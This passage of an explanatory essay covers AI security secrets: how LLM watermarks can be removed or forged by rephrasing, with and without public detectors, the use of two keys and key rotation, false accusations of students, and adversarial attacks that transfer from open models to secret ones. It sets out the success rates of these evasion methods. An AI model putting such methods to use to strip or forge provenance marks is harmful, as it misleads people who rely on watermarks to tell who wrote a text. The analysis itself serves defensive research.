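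Most companies also keep their watermark detectors private, in case attackers use them to check whether their attacks are working. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a public detector would help attackers. It tested two versions of each of two other kinds of watermark, using a detection threshold that wrongly flags one unmarked text in 1,000.

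| What the attacker sees | Successful removal by rephrasing | Successful forgery by rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 70–95% | 0–0.4% |
| A yes or no for each text | 81–99% | 0.3–1.1% |
| A score for each token | 99.5–100% | 6–79% |

Keeping the detector secret therefore does little to prevent removal, but hiding its detailed scores makes forgery much harder. A detector that returns only yes or no seems a reasonable compromise. Attackers can use it to tell when they have rephrased enough, but it hardly helps them forge anything, and the operator can limit how often they use it.

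Milis and colleagues go further and propose using two keys, one of them public. Each key influences about half of the tokens. A forger who sees only the public key will strengthen that half of the watermark and leave the other half weak, so the operator can spot the forgery by comparing the two. They tried this on SynthID-Text too, and it caught most attacks that used the public detector. But in a test on another watermark, attackers who knew about the comparison and limited their changes got up to 45% of their forgeries past both checks. That seems too many if the watermark is meant to prove who wrote a defamatory text, although the attackers had the detailed scores.

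A forger can also learn the watermark from a company's output, without a detector. *MarkSec* (2026) treats this as the usual first step in forgery. The forger can imitate the word choices the key produces without recovering the key. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) reports that a model trained on text with the SynthID watermark learned its pattern, and *DITTO* (2025) found forgery highly effective against SynthID and an older type of watermark.

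How easily a watermark can be forged seems to depend on how many preceding tokens go into the seed. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens but about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four, so a forger will see each four-token sequence repeated far less often. When Milis and colleagues used two tokens, attackers who had studied a collection of marked text could forge the watermark in most cases. With three, they succeeded at most 3% of the time. That doesn't necessarily contradict *DITTO*, which used a different method and watermark. SynthID's developers used four tokens in their experiments. However, longer sequences make the watermark easier to remove. With four, changing one token disturbs its own values and those of the next four tokens.

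The secret detector also creates a problem for honest writers. If a school checks 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves, a detector with a 1% error rate will falsely flag about 100 of them, and those students can't check the result without the key. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents another watermark, uses a statistical formula instead of SynthID's trained detector in its comparison, partly because a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation. The formula makes the error rate easier to calculate. A school could also require an error rate of one in 1,000 before accusing anyone. This would reduce the expected number of false accusations to ten, but the detector would miss more AI text.

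### Replacing an exposed secret

The three kinds of secret differ most in what an operator can do once outsiders have learned them.

| Secret | Can outsiders measure it? | Can the operator restrict access? | Can the operator replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image classifier's gradients | Yes, by smoothing or averaging, if they have the weights | Yes, by keeping the weights private, but attacks from similar models may still work | Only by retraining, which may leave the same weakness |
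| A language model's width and last layer | Exactly through a generous interface, roughly through a narrow one | Yes, at the expense of features that developers use | Only by building or retraining a model |
| A watermark key | They can learn some of its effects from marked text | Yes, by keeping the key and detailed scores private | Yes, for new text |

A watermark key is a random string, so Google can change it without retraining Gemini or making its answers worse. Google appears to take the risk of exposure seriously, since the threat model in *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes its image watermark, includes attackers who have obtained private keys.

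Even after replacing a stolen key, Google would need the old one to recognise text that Gemini wrote before the change, but the thief could use it to mark new text and claim that it was old. A watermark made with the old key would then prove little unless somebody could show that the text existed before the theft. Changing keys regularly would limit the damage to shorter periods, but the detector would have to try more keys on each text. If it tried 20 independent keys, each with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 2% of unmarked texts unless Google also raised the detection threshold.

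### Attacks that transfer

Keeping a model's weights private protects it less than one might expect, because attacks built on one model tend to work on others, which is called transfer. Athalye and colleagues give an example in which an attack made without access to the defended image classifier did more damage than the attack its inventors had designed for it. The classifier, which used ones and zeros, was 67% accurate on adversarial examples made for an ordinary classifier and 80% accurate under its inventors' attack.

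Transfer probably works because models that learn similar tasks from similar data rely on similar features. It is much less reliable than an attack on known weights. The strongest attack on that classifier left it with 30% accuracy. When Li and colleagues used a substitute model to hide pages from AI retrieval systems, most lost only a few percentage points.

But an attacker can try more than one substitute. Suppose an attack built on any one open model has a 20% chance of working on a secret model. An attacker who tries five would succeed at least once with a probability of

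1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

if the attempts were independent. They probably aren't, because an attack that fails on one model often fails for a reason that applies to the others. The operator can also watch for repeated attempts. Still, the secrecy of a model depends partly on what other companies publish, and an operator can't do much about that.

Open models, which anyone can download, also make it easier to measure secret ones. Ellis and colleagues used them to work out the relationship between response time and number of layers, and the tests of obscure facts need them for comparison. The more closely a company's secret model resembles open models, the more outsiders can learn about it by studying them.

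Attempts to remove a watermark by rephrasing also carry over to other models. Rephrasing doesn't depend on which key marked the text, so changing the key would not stop it. Milis and colleagues cite work by Diaa and others, who trained a rephrasing model against known watermarking methods and greatly improved removal without access to a detector.

Changing the key does hinder forgery, because the words one key favours are unrelated to those another favours. A forger who has learned Google's old watermark can't use it to imitate the new one. The forger has to collect newly marked text and start again, though the same method may work the second time.
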